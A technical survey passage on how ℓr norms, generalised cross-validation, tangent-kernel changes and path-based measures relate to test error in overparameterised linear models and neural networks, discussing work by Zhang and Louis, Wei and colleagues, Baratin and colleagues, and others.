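Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, consider every penalty that is a sum of convex functions of the individual weights. Mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, can find the interpolator that minimises such a penalty. For Gaussian features, with P and n in a fixed ratio, they derive a lower bound on the test error of these interpolators. The bound depends on the whole distribution of the true weights, and under certain conditions they construct the penalty that attains it. For isotropic features and Gaussian true weights, this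 penalty is the squared ℓ2 norm.

They took up the question because of an earlier experiment with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Mirror descent with an ℓ1 penalty did worse than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and an ℓ10 penalty did best. Their theory covers only linear models, so it doesn't explain that result.

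## One solution measured by several ℓr norms

Varma and Hassibi changed the shape of the penalty to select a better interpolator. Changing the shape also gives new ways to measure an interpolator that training has already found. The ℓr norm of a weight vector is

‖w‖_r = (Σⱼ |wⱼ|^r)^(1/r),

which is the sum of absolute weights at r = 1 and the ordinary ℓ2 norm at r = 2. A single weight of 1 has norm 1 for every r. Ten thousand weights of 0.01 also have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but their ℓ1.5 norm is 4.6 and their ℓ1 norm is 100. The smaller r is, the more a crowd of tiny weights counts.

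In *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, Zhang and Louis take isotropic Gaussian features of unit variance and the interpolator with the smallest ℓp norm, where 1 < p ≤ 2. They study how its ℓr norms change with the number of training examples, for every r from 1 to p.

### Signal weights and null weights

At the minimum, the gradient of Σⱼ|wⱼ|^p must be a combination of the rows of the feature matrix. Solving for the weights gives

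wⱼ = sign(cⱼ)·|cⱼ|^(1/(p−1)),  with  c = Φᵀα,

for some list α of n numbers. At p = 2 the power is 1, which is the familiar ŵ = Φᵀα. At p = 1.5 the power is 2 and at p = 1.1 it is 10, so a smaller p makes the largest entries of c stand out more.

α has no closed form when p is below 2. Zhang and Louis approximate it by a multiple of the labels y, which makes c a multiple of Φᵀy, the inner products of each feature's training values with the labels. Suppose one feature has a true weight of 1 and all the others are null, with true weights of zero. The signal entry of Φᵀy is then about n. A null entry is random, with a typical size of τ√n, where τ² = ‖w*‖² + σ² is the variance of the labels. With 10,000 examples and little noise, the signal entry is about 100 times as large as a typical null entry.

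But there are many null features. Feature j contributes cⱼwⱼ to the overlap between the predictions and the labels, and this is proportional to |cⱼ|^q with q = p/(p−1). The signal features together contribute about n^q·W, where W = Σⱼ|w*ⱼ|^q, and the null features contribute about P·τ^q·n^(q/2). The two are equal at a transition sample size n⋆ given, up to constants, by

n⋆^(q/2) = P·τ^q/W.

Below n⋆, the null features do most of the fitting. Above it, the signal features do. For a single signal feature of weight 1, P = 50,000 and σ = 0.1, this puts n⋆ at about 7 for p = 1.1, 1,400 for p = 1.5 and 29,000 for p = 1.9. (If P grows in proportion to n, the powers of n cancel at p = 2, so more data never brings about a transition.)

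### The threshold r⋆ = 2(p−1)

Above n⋆, which norms keep growing depends on the null weights. With clean labels and P growing in proportion to n, moving a small amount δ of weight off the signal feature reduces Σⱼ|wⱼ|^p by about pδ. The null features must then make up the difference with about n weights of size δ/√n, which adds roughly δ^p·n^(1−p/2) to the sum. Balancing the reduction against the increase gives null weights of size n^(−1/(2(p−1))), the same rate as in the theorem of Zhang and Louis.

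Each null weight shrinks, but their number grows. Their joint contribution to the ℓr norm is proportional to

n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

The exponent is positive when r is below r⋆ = 2(p−1), so the ℓr norm grows without bound as n increases. When r is above r⋆, the null part vanishes and the norm levels off at a value set by the signal. For r between 1 and p, some norms grow and others level off only if p is between 1.5 and 2. For smaller p, every ℓr norm with r above 1 levels off. Well below n⋆, the null part grows faster, as n^(1/r − 1/2).

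At p = 1.75 the threshold is 1.5, and the null part grows as n^(1/r − 2/3). The table shows the effect, above n⋆, of making both the training set and the number of features 64 times larger. The last column applies Koehler and colleagues' bound for Gaussian inputs, which multiplies the squared norm by the squared dual norm of the features and divides by n.

| r | ℓr norm of the weights | Bound on test error from this norm |
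|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times larger | 4 times smaller, up to a logarithm |
| 1.2 | 2 times larger | 4 times smaller |
| 1.5 | about the same | 4 times smaller |
| 1.75 | about the same | 1.8 times smaller |

All four rows describe the same weights. Their test error, here the squared ℓ2 distance to w*, falls as n^(−1/3), so it also becomes 4 times smaller. The ℓ1 norm quadruples, so someone who tracked only that norm might conclude that the model was overfitting more. The ℓ1.75 norm doesn't change, so tracking it wouldn't show the improvement either.

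Zhang and Louis advise tracking a norm above the threshold as a stable measure of capacity, but the last column of the table suggests that a norm that levels off isn't necessarily a better guide to test error. A large ℓ1 norm can still give a small bound because its dual norm, the size of the largest feature, hardly grows with P. The norms at or below the threshold therefore give bounds that fall as fast as the error does, while the ℓ1.75 norm, which training minimises, gives a bound that falls too slowly.

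### Noisy labels

The theorem also claims a plateau for noisy labels, and this can't be right when P grows in proportion to n. Let ε be the noise in the training labels. For any interpolator w and any r above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

⟨ε, y⟩ = ⟨Φᵀε, w⟩ ≤ ‖Φᵀε‖_{r/(r−1)} · ‖w‖_r.

The left side is about nσ². Each entry of Φᵀε has a typical size of σ√n, so its norm on the right is about σ√n·P^(1−1/r). Up to a constant, therefore,

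‖w‖_r ≥ σ√n·P^(1/r − 1),

which grows as σ·n^(1/r − 1/2) when P is proportional to n. Every ℓr norm with r below 2 must then grow, whatever p is. (At r = 2 the bound is constant, and it takes features of unequal strength, as in the near-interpolators of Wang and colleagues, to force the ℓ2 norm up.)

The gap is in the proof's argument that α is about as long as the chosen multiple of y. The argument bounds both lengths from above by the same quantity, then concludes that the first is at most a constant times the second. This requires the second bound to be tight, which is true below n⋆ but not above it. The proof therefore establishes the threshold r⋆ only for clean labels, or for noise so weak that its effect hasn't yet appeared.

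### What the experiments test

Zhang and Louis computed the interpolators for p = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, with 50,000 features, up to about 5,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1. With one signal feature, the p = 1.5 curves bend near the predicted 1,400 examples and then flatten. At p = 1.9, where the transition lies far outside the tested range, the norms grow roughly as √n, as the theory predicts for a fixed number of features. The flattening is consistent with the lower bound for noisy labels, because at r = 1.5 and n = 5,000, fitting this much noise requires a norm of only about 0.16, while the signal contributes 1.

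They then spread the signal evenly over 50 features, keeping its total squared size at 1. This delayed the transition for p = 1.5 to the edge of the plotted range or beyond. The formula for n⋆ gives about 5,000 here.

The experiments support the transition much better than the threshold. For the three values of p, r⋆ is 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. In the first two cases every norm with r above 1 should level off, and in the third the data never reach the transition. The number of features also stays fixed, so the null part from clean labels shrinks above n⋆ for every r. So no plot shows one norm growing and another levelling off beyond the transition at the predicted rates.

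The paper plots test error next to the norms but derives no formula or bound for the error. With 5,000 signal features and p = 1.1, test error first rises and then falls as the amount of data grows, a form of double descent, while the ℓ1.1 norm rises throughout. A rising norm therefore accompanies both worse and better predictions within this one curve. With p = 1.5 or 1.9, the error falls throughout, and the norms still drift upwards.

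### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network computes a linear function whose weights are coordinatewise products of the parameters in its layers. Zhao's model, in which each weight is the square of another variable, is a simple case. As there, training from very small parameters favours a small ℓ1 norm, whereas training from large ones favours a small ℓ2 norm. Between these extremes, gradient flow on a two-layer network selects the interpolator that minimises

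Q(w) = a² Σⱼ q(wⱼ/a²),  with  q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2),

where a is the scale of the starting parameters. The function q(z) is close to z²/4 for small z and grows like z·ln z for large z.

Zhang and Louis translate a into an effective p by evaluating this penalty on vectors of ℓ2 norm 1 with k equal nonzero entries. For such a vector, Σⱼ|wⱼ|^p is exactly k^(1−p/2). They plot ln Q against ln k, fit a straight line and calculate p from its slope. The scales a = 0.00102, 0.0664 and 0.229 correspond to p = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9.

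The translation is only an average, because Q isn't a power function. At a = 0.0664, its local exponent is about 1.2 for a vector with one nonzero entry and about 1.9 for one with 10,000. There is therefore no reason to expect the exact growth exponents to carry over, and the paper doesn't draw the theoretical curves on these plots. The qualitative pattern still holds. The norms flatten early for networks with a small starting scale and keep growing roughly as √n for those with a large one, and spreading the signal over 50 features delays the transition.

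The learning rate also matters. With a = 0.00102 and clean labels, the ℓ1.1 norm is nearly flat at every learning rate Zhang and Louis tried. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the norm grows throughout at a learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.001 it rises and then settles back towards a plateau. They suggest that large steps with noise act like a temperature, spreading out the weights and raising the effective p.

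A simpler explanation is that the network trained at the lowest learning rate had probably not finished fitting its labels. By the lower bound for noisy labels, fitting 4,000 of them exactly requires an ℓ1.1 norm of at least 5.7, and this network's norm stays below 4. Training time matters in these networks in any case, since *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi) finds that a network with a small starting scale a needs a time proportional to ln(1/a) to descend to the minimum-ℓ1 solution.

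### Why rescaling the ℓ2 norm can't do this

A rescaled norm ‖w‖_A stays within a constant factor of the ℓ2 norm if the eigenvalues of the metric A stay between two fixed positive numbers as P grows, so all such norms grow or level off together. The ℓ1 norm can exceed the ℓ2 norm by a factor of up to √P, which makes the split at r⋆ possible. A metric can turn the ℓ2 norm into the ℓ1 norm only if it is fitted to the weights.

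The two families also select interpolators differently. With a rescaled ℓ2 norm, the interpolator for the sum of two label vectors is the sum of their interpolators, but this fails for p below 2 because the weights are powers of c.

For r ≠ 2, the ℓr norms also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating isotropic Gaussian features leaves their distribution and the ℓ2 norm of the weights unchanged, but it can turn a target with one nonzero weight into one with P small weights, raising its ℓ1 norm from 1 to as much as √P. A small p therefore favours targets that are sparse in these particular features.

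### More than two descents

The norm used to choose the interpolator also changes the shape of the error curve as features are added. In *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, Li and Wei (2021) study noisy regression with Gaussian features, where a fixed fraction of the true weights is nonzero. They derive the exact limiting error of the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm as n and P grow in a fixed ratio.

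Just past P = n, the error falls from its peak, as it does for the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator. If the fraction of nonzero weights is small enough for the given signal-to-noise ratio, the error then rises again before a final descent towards the error of predicting zero everywhere. This is the third descent, counting the one before P reaches n. In the settings Li and Wei plot, the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator has only one descent beyond P = n. The extra descent is clear in their simulations with 100 examples.

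They also ran a version with the number of nonzero true weights fixed at 30, so every feature added after the first 30 is null, meaning it doesn't affect the labels. Any earlier interpolator still fits the training data if the new feature is given zero weight. Beyond P = n, the smallest ℓ1 norm therefore cannot rise as features are added, while the test error falls, rises and falls again.

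## Kernels taken from neural networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but it is nearly linear in small changes to them. If f_w(x) is the output of a network with weights w, then changing the weights by a small vector δ changes the output by about

⟨δ, Φ_w(x)⟩,  with  Φ_w(x) = ∇_w f_w(x).

The entries of Φ_w(x) are the network's tangent features, one for each weight. Near w, the network behaves like a linear model with these features and weight vector δ. Like any other features, they have a kernel matrix K and a covariance Σ, and δᵀΣδ is approximately the mean squared change in the output.

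This metric depends on the weights as well as on the function. For example, the network f(x) = v·max(0, ux), with u, v and x all positive, has tangent features vx and ux, so its kernel at u = v = 1 is 2xx′. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 doesn't change the function, but the features become 0.1x and 10x, and the kernel becomes 100.01xx′. The next gradient step then changes the output about 50 times as much.

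Very wide networks trained with a small learning rate keep nearly the same tangent features throughout, so kernel regression describes them well. In ordinary networks, the features change during training, and the metric changes with them.

### Predicting test error on realistic kernels

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, froze the tangent features of several ResNet image classifiers, some with random weights and others pretrained on ImageNet, and ran kernel ridge regression on them. The pretrained kernels performed well. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, a pretrained ResNet-34 kernel had a test error of 19.0%, compared with 15.9% for fine-tuning the whole network and 33.9% for regression on its last layer.

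They used these kernels to test three ways of predicting test error from the training data:

- The norm-based predictor is ‖ŵ‖/√n. For a fixed kernel, the average squared length of the feature vectors hardly changes with n, so this is the ℓ2 Rademacher bound up to a constant.
- The spectrum-based predictor uses the eigenvalues of K and assumes that the true weights have the same average size in every direction. It has two free numbers, for signal and noise, which Wei and colleagues fitted to the observed test errors. This gave it an advantage over the other two.
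- Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which statisticians have used since the 1970s, corrects the training error for overfitting.

The table gives the correlation of each predictor with the test error, over many training-set sizes and ridge penalties.

| Network and dataset | Norm | Spectrum | GCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | −0.584 | 0.080 | 0.996 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.641 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
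| Pretrained ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | −0.507 | 0.846 | 0.996 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, Flowers-102 | −0.786 | 0.665 | 0.999 |
| Pretrained ResNet-101, Food-101 | −0.483 | 0.718 | 0.979 |

The norm's correlation with the error is negative in every row, which is the wrong sign. A strong ridge penalty shrinks the weights and can raise the error, which might produce this correlation by itself. But Wei and colleagues found the same trend without a penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, ‖ŵ‖/√n grew with n while the interpolator's test error fell.

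The predictors also give different estimates of how much more data helps. With a tuned penalty on CIFAR-100, the test error fell as n^(−0.124). GCV predicted the same exponent and the spectrum-based predictor gave −0.070, while the norm-based predictor grew as n^(0.166).

### Generalised cross-validation as a rescaled norm

With a ridge penalty λ, the fit leaves a fraction λ/(λⱼ + λ) of the labels' component along uⱼ unfitted. GCV divides the mean squared training error by the square of the average fraction:

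GCV = training error ÷ [(1/n) Σⱼ λ/(λⱼ + λ)]².

Both parts go to zero with λ, but their ratio doesn't. The training error is (λ²/n)·yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y, so the factors of λ² cancel and the limit for the minimum-norm interpolator is

n·yᵀK⁻²y / (Tr K⁻¹)².

The numerator contains a squared norm of the same weights ŵ. Let (ΦᵀΦ)⁺ be the pseudoinverse of ΦᵀΦ, which inverts its nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. Writing aⱼ = uⱼᵀy as before,

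ŵᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁺ŵ = Σⱼ aⱼ²/λⱼ² = yᵀK⁻²y,

whereas the ordinary squared ℓ2 norm is Σⱼ aⱼ²/λⱼ = yᵀK⁻¹y. GCV is therefore a squared norm in a different metric, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the training inputs.

This metric counts weak directions even more heavily than the ℓ2 norm does. The denominator corrects for this, because Tr K⁻¹ is also large when there are many weak directions.

The GCV formula can be derived from leave-one-out cross-validation. If we remove example i, fit the others exactly and predict yᵢ, the error is αᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, with α = K⁻¹y. Replacing each (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ with the average, Tr K⁻¹/n, and taking the mean of the squared errors gives GCV, since ‖α‖² = yᵀK⁻²y. The quantity 1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the squared distance from example i's feature vector to the span of the others, so GCV keeps information that Liang and Recht's mistake bound discards.

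The next table applies the formula to two earlier examples, where the squared norm times the trace was sometimes a poor guide. The first two rows have ten signal features, 10,000 training examples and many weak features. The last two rows have a single strong direction that contains the target.

| Example | Squared norm × trace/n | GCV | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features with total variance 10 | 2.00 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
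| Weak features with total variance 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Spike strength 100 | 52 | 26 | 26 |
| Spike strength 10,000 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Unlike the bound from Proposition 14, GCV keeps the eigenvalues, and its metric doesn't depend on the labels.

But GCV can't be used to choose between interpolators of the same labels. Any interpolator other than ŵ has the form ŵ + z, where z is orthogonal to the training features, and z has length zero in the metric (ΦᵀΦ)⁺. They all therefore get the same score, even those that predict very badly, and that score estimates only the error of ŵ.

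It is also an estimate, not a guaranteed bound, and it requires the test data to come from the same distribution as the training data. Wei and colleagues prove that, if the features obey a standard law for large random matrices, its error is at most of order 1/(λ√n), up to slowly growing factors, where λ is the penalty when the loss is averaged over examples. The guarantee doesn't require w* to be short, but it doesn't cover the limit λ = 0. In the experiments, more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms, and they were least accurate at small penalties.

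### A target with no useful norm

The norm-based predictor fails on these kernels because the target w* has an extremely large norm. With clean labels, ŵ is the projection of w* onto the span of the training features, so ‖ŵ‖ can't exceed ‖w*‖. If ‖ŵ‖ keeps growing quickly as data are added, ‖w*‖ must be very large, and Wei and colleagues suggest treating it as infinite.

The model of the kernels uses two power laws. The k-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance falls as k^(−1−γ), and the squared true weight along the k-th eigenvector scales as k^(−δ). Without noise and with the best ridge penalty, the test error then falls as n^(−(γ+δ)), where n is the number of training examples.

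The estimates of δ were negative for every dataset, so the true weights get larger as the directions get weaker. An interpolator recovers roughly the n strongest directions, so its squared norm grows like n^(1−δ), which is faster than n. The error still falls because the features weaken faster than the weights grow.

| ResNet-34 kernel on CIFAR-100 | γ | δ | Predicted exponent γ + δ | Measured exponent |
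|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

With ten times as much data, the error falls by about 3% for the random kernel and 25% for the pretrained one. Pretraining helps because the target is much better aligned with the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A prediction based only on the spectrum would be that pretraining hurts, because the pretrained kernel's eigenvalues decay more slowly.

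Label noise is a special case of a target with a huge norm. Suppose y = ⟨w*, Φ(x)⟩ + ξ, where ξ is noise. We can add a feature √t·ξ with weight 1/√t, which makes the labels an exact linear function of the features. As t goes to zero, the extra feature becomes too weak to help with prediction while its true weight goes to infinity, and ridge regression on the enlarged features approaches regression with noisy labels.

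### How training changes the tangent kernel

In the main part of their 2020 paper, Baratin and colleagues followed the tangent features of ordinary networks during training. In one experiment, they trained VGG19, a 19-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and evaluated the tangent kernel on 100 images at a time. The network has ten outputs per image, one for each class, so the kernel matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 eigenvalues.

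By the time the network fitted all its training labels, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones. To measure this, Baratin and colleagues divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get shares μⱼ, and define the effective rank as

exp(−Σⱼ μⱼ ln μⱼ).

The effective rank equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Early in training, it fell below 10% of its initial value with clean labels, and below 20% when half the labels were random. The top 40 eigenvalues eventually made up more than 70% of the trace.

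The strong directions also became more similar to the labels. The measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment, which compares K with the matrix YYᵀ built from the labels:

Tr[K_c(YYᵀ)_c] / (‖K_c‖_F·‖(YYᵀ)_c‖_F).

The subscript c means the features have mean zero, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it rose above 0.5 for several middle layers. On a mixture of 10,000 ordinary digits and 1,000 digits with random labels, it rose faster and further for the ordinary digits. When many labels were wrong, the effective rank stayed low while test accuracy improved, then began to rise again when the network started to overfit.

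This need not contradict the slower eigenvalue decay that Wei and colleagues found after pretraining, because the effective rank mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues, while a decay exponent describes the long tail. The training tasks also differed. Baratin and colleagues tested VGG19's kernel on the same labels the network had learned, whereas the ResNets had been trained on ImageNet. Both papers found that training improved alignment.

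### SuperNat

Baratin and colleagues wanted to show in a linear model how such changes could help generalisation. Their algorithm, SuperNat, repeats three steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step δw on the current features Φₜ.
2. Find the rescaling matrix A that minimises ‖δw‖_A·√(Tr K_A). This product is the Rademacher bound for a single step, up to the factor 1/n.
3. Replace the weights w with Aᵀw and the features Φₜ with A⁻¹Φₜ.

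The third step doesn't change the function, but it changes the direction of the next gradient step. In the original coordinates, the algorithm is gradient descent with a preconditioner learned during training.

If A can only stretch the directions vⱼ, the best choice again has a closed form. Let r be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, which for squared loss is proportional to the remaining error. The step has length η√λⱼ·|uⱼᵀr| along vⱼ, where η is the learning rate. Minimising the product gives νⱼ = C/|uⱼᵀr|, so the eigenvalues change according to

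λⱼ → λⱼ·|uⱼᵀr|,

up to a common factor. Directions with a large remaining error become stronger, and those with a small one become weaker. If two directions start with equal eigenvalues and remaining errors of 1 and 0.1, the first is ten times as strong after one step and, when the steps are small, nearly a hundred times as strong after two.

The regression test has one useful feature with variance 1, d = 10 noise features with variance 0.1 each, and n = 50 training examples. The labels equal the useful feature plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 0.1 that the matrix φ_noise φ_noiseᵀ projects onto the noise features, where φ_noise holds the training values of those features. SuperNat had a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent because it learned the useful feature and then nearly stopped moving in the noise directions.

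This test is limited because the model has 11 weights and 50 examples, so it isn't overparameterised, and only one weight vector fits the labels exactly. That solution has an average excess error of σ²n/d = 0.5. SuperNat can have a lower error only if it doesn't reach that solution, so its benefit is a form of early stopping. Ordinary gradient descent also learns the useful feature first, because that feature's eigenvalue is about ten times larger than the others. By a rough calculation, stopping it at the best time would bring the error below 0.05.

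The freezing also depends on the constant C, which the formula does not specify. If we rescale the eigenvalues after every step to keep the largest fixed, the noise directions start to strengthen again once the remaining signal is smaller than the remaining noise. Baratin and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and leave open whether SuperNat would be useful for real networks.

### Adding up the training path

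SuperNat also suggested a way to measure the complexity of a network. For a linear model whose features follow a fixed sequence Φₜ, consider all functions built from steps of length at most mₜ. Baratin and colleagues prove that

R̂ ≤ (1/n) Σₜ mₜ·‖Φₜ‖_F,

where ‖Φₜ‖_F = √(Tr Kₜ). The proof applies the earlier argument to each step and adds the results. For a neural network, they propose the measure

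Σₜ ‖δwₜ‖₂·‖Φₜ‖_F,

where δwₜ is the actual training step and Φₜ is the matrix of tangent features at that moment. It measures the length of the whole path and gives each step the metric that applied at the time.

They tested it in three settings, training every network until its loss reached 0.01. They varied the width of a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, the share of corrupted labels for a similar network with 256 hidden units, and the number of channels in VGG19 on CIFAR-10. The largest networks had about four million parameters. Of the measures they compared, only this one and a measure Neyshabur and colleagues proposed in 2018 followed the shape of the generalisation gap (the difference between test and training error) in all three settings.

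The results are encouraging, but they come from only three experiments, none of which changed the optimiser. Baratin and colleagues call the measure heuristic because the theorem holds only if the sequence of features is fixed in advance, whereas a real network's features depend on its training data.

If the features stay constant, the measure is at least √(Tr K) times the distance between the first and last weights, since a path is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. It can therefore improve on the ordinary norm bound only when the features change in a helpful way. The measure also counts steps that only lengthen the weight vector. These steps don't change the function of many networks, because normalisation layers make the output independent of the overall scale of the weights.

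### Norms of whole networks

Researchers have also tried to predict generalisation from the final weights alone. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) explain why the raw norm can't do this. Rescaling the hidden units changes the norm but not the function. For classifiers, the norm also mostly reflects how long training lasted, because once the network fits all the training labels, the usual cross-entropy loss can fall to zero only if the outputs go to infinity.

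Their ℓ2 measure was therefore the product of the layers' squared norms divided by the squared margin. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, it was higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference grew with more data. The measure also rose with test error when they added images with random labels to steer training towards worse solutions.

The effect of width was harder to explain. In a two-layer network on MNIST, the measure and the test error both fell as the width increased to 128 hidden units. Beyond that, the measure rose while the test error continued to fall.

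Another possible correction is to measure the distance from the starting weights, since the linear approximation concerns the change δ, not w itself. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, studies this distance and includes a section on the ineffectiveness of norms that ignore the starting weights. But he also shows that in some overparameterised problems, every bound based on uniform convergence is vacuous, so choosing a better norm can't make such bounds informative there.

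More recent tests are less favourable to both ideas. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained three kinds of network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using different optimisers, learning rates and stopping rules. They compared pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The table shows the typical ratio between the two networks' values for each measure.

| Measure | Typical ratio at nearly equal test error |
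|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 norm of all weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' ℓ2 norms | about 10²⁰ |

The weights' distance from their starting point was less stable than the plain norm. A low ratio alone doesn't make a measure good, since the number of parameters is perfectly stable but explains nothing here.

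The path norm tracked generalisation well in the small two-layer networks of Wang and colleagues, but not in a ResNet-50. With the Adam optimiser, corrupting more labels raised the path norm at one learning rate and lowered it at another that differed by a factor of ten.

Zhang and Louis also constructed a case in which the norm can grow without affecting the function. If a network's output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay can give the same function at every step as training with a constant learning rate. If the weights grow by an extra 1% per step, their norm is 21,000 times larger after a thousand steps. In an MNIST experiment of this kind, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

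One bound did follow both the difficulty of the dataset and the benefit of more data. It uses the probability that a network with random weights classifies the whole training set correctly, which Zhang and Louis estimate with a Gaussian process, a random function whose covariance is a fixed kernel. In the regression version of such a model, minus twice the log probability density of the labels is

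yᵀK⁻¹y + ln det K + n·ln 2π.

This approach also uses the squared ℓ2 norm, but adds a second term that accounts for the eigenvalues, much as the trace does in GCV. Because the kernel is fixed, this approach can't detect differences between optimisers or the benefits of learning new features.

Other recent work is mostly critical of norm-based bounds. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) both call them generally vacuous for large networks and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. Both cite the same comparison by Jiang and colleagues for the negative correlation, so they aren't independent evidence of it. According to *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026), most norm-based bounds still depend on a product of the layers' norms, which is the least stable quantity in the table.

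*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a positive result for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proves that the smallest weight norm of any such network that computes a function is asymptotically equivalent to the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity.

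Fixed precision removes most of the freedom to rescale the weights. If every nonzero weight has a size between two fixed positive numbers, the squared ℓ2 norm is within a constant factor of the number of nonzero weights. Listing S connections takes about S·ln S bits, which explains the logarithm. The choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 hardly matters either, because the sum of absolute weights is also within a constant factor of the number of nonzero weights. However, the theorem concerns the smallest norm over all networks that compute the function, and a trained network's own norm is only an upper bound on that minimum.
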